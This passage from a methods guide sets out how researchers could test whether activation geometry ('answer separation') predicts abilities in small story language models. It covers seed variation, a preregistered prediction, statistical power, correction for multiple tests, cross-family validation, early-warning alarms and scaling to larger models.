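| Subject–verb agreement | The dogs near the tree | were | was |

A model's score is the share of prompts where it gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Half of the object prompts use the form "Leo got the ball from Mia", and half of the contrast prompts put the unwanted colour first, so a model that always picks the last name or colour mentioned also scores 50 per cent. In the agreement prompts, the second noun is singular in half of the prompts for each correct answer, so matching the second noun also gives 50 per cent.

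Researchers can test an indicator only on abilities that some models have and others lack. Zhao and colleagues produced such a split by varying the share of exam questions in the further training data for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. At 5 per cent, most of its 80 runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all scored around the guessing level or higher. A pilot with a few extra seeds can find a similar intermediate mix for the story models. If every pilot model can track objects, the researchers remove some of the stories in which characters give things away. They don't use the pilot models for any other result.

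### How much do seeds differ?

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so each size has ten seeds.

Changing the seed barely affected average accuracy, but it changed many individual answers. The team measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. At that level, two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time on a question with four equally popular options. Some of the disagreement is probably guessing, but models with the same average may also know different things, which is a reason to test particular abilities. On four of the eight benchmarks, models of every size did no better than chance, so any correlation with those scores would be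 a correlation with noise.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. Two failed runs can create a correlation by themselves. Suppose eight normal runs are divided equally among the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number is the indicator and the second is the score. Their correlation is zero, but adding two failed runs at (−5, −5) raises it to 0.83. The researchers therefore define a loss spike in advance and report every result with and without the runs that had one.

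### One indicator and one written prediction

Effective rank would be a poor choice here because earlier studies disagree about whether a high or a low value is better. The example uses answer separation, which is the standard measure of cluster variability turned upside down:

$$S = \frac{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the section on clustering, but each class now contains the prompts that share a right answer. The "bed" and "park" clusters in the earlier example have a separation of 10. The calculation requires the right answers but not the model's answers.

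For each ability, the researchers measure $S$ on 2,000 prompts that they don't use for scoring, at the last token of the prompt and halfway through the network. The indicator could well fail, since Doimo and colleagues found models that answered questions correctly even though their activations showed almost no clustering by answer.

Before scoring any model, the researchers save all the values of $S$ and publish a dated prediction:

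> Among models of the same size and family, those with higher answer separation for an ability will score higher on it. The pooled correlation will be positive, with p below 0.017, for at least two of the three abilities.

The threshold is 0.05 divided by three, because there are three abilities to test. The same document fixes the prompts, layer, token, exclusion rules and analysis code.

### How many models are enough?

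The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result when the relation is real. To calculate it, researchers convert a correlation $r$ into a quantity whose standard error depends only on the number of models $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For 80 per cent power at the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of models needed is

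$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3$$

A true correlation of 0.3 gives $z = 0.31$ and $n = 85$.

| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% |
| 21 | 0.43 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 120 | 0.18 | 92% |

Wu and Papyan's seed test used 21 models. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation below 0.43 is not significant, so a study can detect a true correlation of 0.3 only if it overestimates it.

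The 135 models form nine groups of 15. Computing the correlation within each group and then averaging the $z$ values removes the effects of size and family. Each group's sample size is reduced by three, from 15 to 12, so the standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{9 \times 12}$, or about 0.096. To be significant at the stricter threshold of 0.017, the pooled correlation must exceed about 0.23. The power to detect a true correlation of 0.3 is then 79 per cent, provided the relation is about equally strong in every group.

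Noisy scores reduce this power. Suppose the true accuracies of models in one group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about the largest spread between seeds that Magnusson and colleagues reported for models with a billion parameters. Scoring each model on 500 prompts can add a random error of 2.2 points, which would shrink a correlation of 0.3 to 0.2. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes 194 models. With 5,000 prompts, the error is 0.7 points and the correlation falls only to 0.28. Running more prompts takes far less compute than training another hundred models, so the example uses 5,000 prompts per ability.

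### One hundred and eighty chances to be wrong

Suppose the researchers had not chosen an indicator in advance. In a 12-layer model, they could try five measures at every layer and at three token positions, which makes 5 × 12 × 3 = 180 tests. Even if no measure is related to ability, an average of nine tests will have a p-value below 0.05. Neighbouring layers have similar geometry, so false positives tend to occur in adjacent layers. On a graph of correlation against depth, they can look like a real peak in the middle of the network.

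The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00028. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 then takes about 212 models instead of 85. This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. A better method is to shuffle the scores among models of the same size and family, find the strongest of the 180 correlations, and repeat this 10,000 times. The strongest real correlation is significant if it is stronger than 95 per cent of the strongest shuffled ones.

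The researchers can still search freely on the pilot models, as long as they test the winner on new ones.

### Does geometry improve on loss and size?

To find out whether separation adds anything to loss and size, the researchers fit two formulas for each ability:

$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \log(\text{size})$$

$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \log(\text{size}) + d \cdot S$$

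They measure the loss of every model on the same mixture of unseen stories from both datasets. They then fit both formulas on two families, predict the third family's scores, and repeat this until they have left out each family once. This test is harder than the five-fold validation in which Kulkarni and colleagues found that activation rank added almost nothing, because most of the models left out in that validation probably had close relatives among the models used for fitting.

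Suppose the average errors for object tracking, in percentage points, are:

| Family left out | Loss and size | Loss, size and separation |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleStories | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| TinyStories | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Different transformer design | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The average error falls from 6.4 to 6.0, but separation makes the predictions worse for the third family. This suggests that separation helps across datasets but perhaps not across transformer designs. Having 135 models adds little certainty, because the question is how well the indicator will work on a new family, and there are only three.

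### How much geometry does behaviour already reveal?

The strong hypothesis requires geometry to show something that behaviour does not. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's geometry can be recovered from its answers alone. The study tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. It took 313 rounds per noun to cover the rest of the list. In the free-association task, the model named five words related to a noun, 126 times for each noun.

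Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if they lead to similar responses, and similar in geometry if their centred activations point in similar directions. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity, averaged over models, layers and prompts, was 0.43 for forced choice but only 0.18 for free association. The same geometry therefore seems much harder to infer from free association than from forced choice. Researchers need to try a good behavioural test before claiming that geometry contains information that can't be found in behaviour.

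The average geometry of the other seven models predicted a model's activations better than its own behaviour did, with a correlation of 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues also used this shared geometry and two older language tools to predict the similarities between nouns left out of the fit. These explained 56.9 per cent of the variation on average, and adding the model's behaviour raised this to 58.7 per cent. Most of the predictable geometry was therefore common to all the models, so it cannot show which of them has an ability. The unpredicted part may include noise or details of the words unrelated to meaning, so it is not necessarily hidden ability. The study also covers only similarity between nouns, which is not a task that a model passes or fails.

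In the worked example, the test of the strong hypothesis uses only models that score below 60 per cent on an ability. The researchers briefly fine-tune each model on 32 examples, with the safeguards described earlier for telling elicitation from teaching. They first predict the improvement from the starting score, loss and size, then check whether adding $S$ improves the prediction. They also record the improvement on the other two abilities. If high separation for object tracking predicts equally large gains in verb agreement, the separation probably reflects how fast a model learns in general.

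This test has less power. If 40 per cent of the models score below 60 per cent, 54 models are left for each ability. These are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.37, but somewhat too few after allowing for differences between groups.

### Scoring an early warning

The researchers can use the same runs to test whether separation predicts an ability before it appears. They set an alarm threshold for $S$ on the pilot runs and apply it to every checkpoint of the main runs. They count an ability as present once its score reaches 75 per cent and stays there for three checkpoints. The hit rate is the share of runs gaining the ability in which the alarm went off first, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm went off. The researchers also record the lead time of every hit.

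The indicator has to beat a rule based only on the training step, which did as well as effective rank in Billa's study. Such a rule could often do well in ordinary language models too. In the PolyPythias models, accuracy and the information that probes could read from the activations began to improve at around step 1,000, and most of the probe scores levelled off near step 10,000, whatever the seed. But a rule that always raises an alarm at step 1,000 gives a false alarm in every run that never gains the ability. A geometric indicator is useful if it gives far fewer false alarms than this rule at a similar hit rate and lead time.

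Even a good alarm is often wrong when the ability is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs will gain an ability, and the alarm has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It goes off in 90 of the 100 runs that gain the ability and in 180 of the 900 that don't. Only 90 of the 270 alarms are right, or one in three. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the ability is:

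| Runs that gain the ability | Correct alarms, 20% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms, 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 82% | 98% |

The pilot deliberately produces a set of models in which roughly half have each ability, so most alarms in the study could be right even if most would be wrong in practice, where the ability may be rarer. The researchers should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately so that readers can calculate how often an alarm would be right at their own base rate.

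Explaining the accuracy of a finished run is also much easier than forecasting it. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with a set of statistics, sorted the checkpoints into five states, and counted how often each run was in each state. For the ten largest models, these counts explained 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. However, five counts with a fixed total would explain about 44 per cent of the variation in random scores for ten runs, and two failed runs account for much of the variation in the real scores, so the result is weaker than it sounds. The failed runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped, but the team still needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84 per cent of training, to predict final accuracy reliably.

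### From small models to larger ones

Some evidence suggests that measurements developed on small models carry over to larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that states defined using models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters explained more than 90 per cent of the variation among the models with 410 million, while states from the models with 14 million explained only 18 per cent. But the two failed runs dominate this result too, so it shows that small models can help identify a failed large run, not that they can help rank normal ones. The states also describe weights rather than activations. Billa found that effective rank put sets of prompts in nearly the same order in small and large Pythia models, but this compares prompts, not models with and without an ability.

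The larger models in the worked example have 35 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 512. The researchers keep the same formula, prompts and token position, and "halfway through the network" now means layer 6. They publish a new prediction, train 30 models from different random seeds, and run the test once. The chance of a significant result is about 80 per cent if the true correlation is 0.5, but only 36 per cent if it is 0.3. A negative result would therefore rule out a strong relation but not a modest one.

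The ranking and the alarm threshold need separate tests. If separation were twice as high in every larger model, it could still rank them correctly while the old threshold set off an alarm for all of them. If the indicator fails, the researchers can adjust it, but they must then test the adjusted version on new large models. They can also check the indicator on the ten public PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters, which requires no training, though the correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant.

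### Which results would count for or against the hypotheses

The researchers also decide in advance how to interpret the possible results:

| | Weak hypothesis: geometry correlates with ability | Strong hypothesis: geometry shows abilities that behaviour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The written prediction holds, separation reduces the error in all three left-out families, and the correlation recurs at 35 million parameters | Among low-scoring models, higher separation predicts larger gains from light fine-tuning, mainly in the matching ability, and the alarm beats the step-only rule |
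| Weakened | The correlation is real but adds nothing to loss and size, or occurs in only one family | Separation predicts equal gains in all three abilities, or the alarm does no better than the step-only rule |
| Refuted | The pooled correlations are near zero, which with 135 models rules out true values above about 0.2 | Low-scoring models with high separation gain no more than those with low separation, and many models do the tasks well without any separation |

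A refutation would apply only to answer separation at the middle layer, since another measure could still work. The same study could also confirm the weak hypothesis and refute the strong one. Separation would then be a reasonable way to rank ordinary story models, but researchers should not use it to look for abilities that don't appear in a model's answers.
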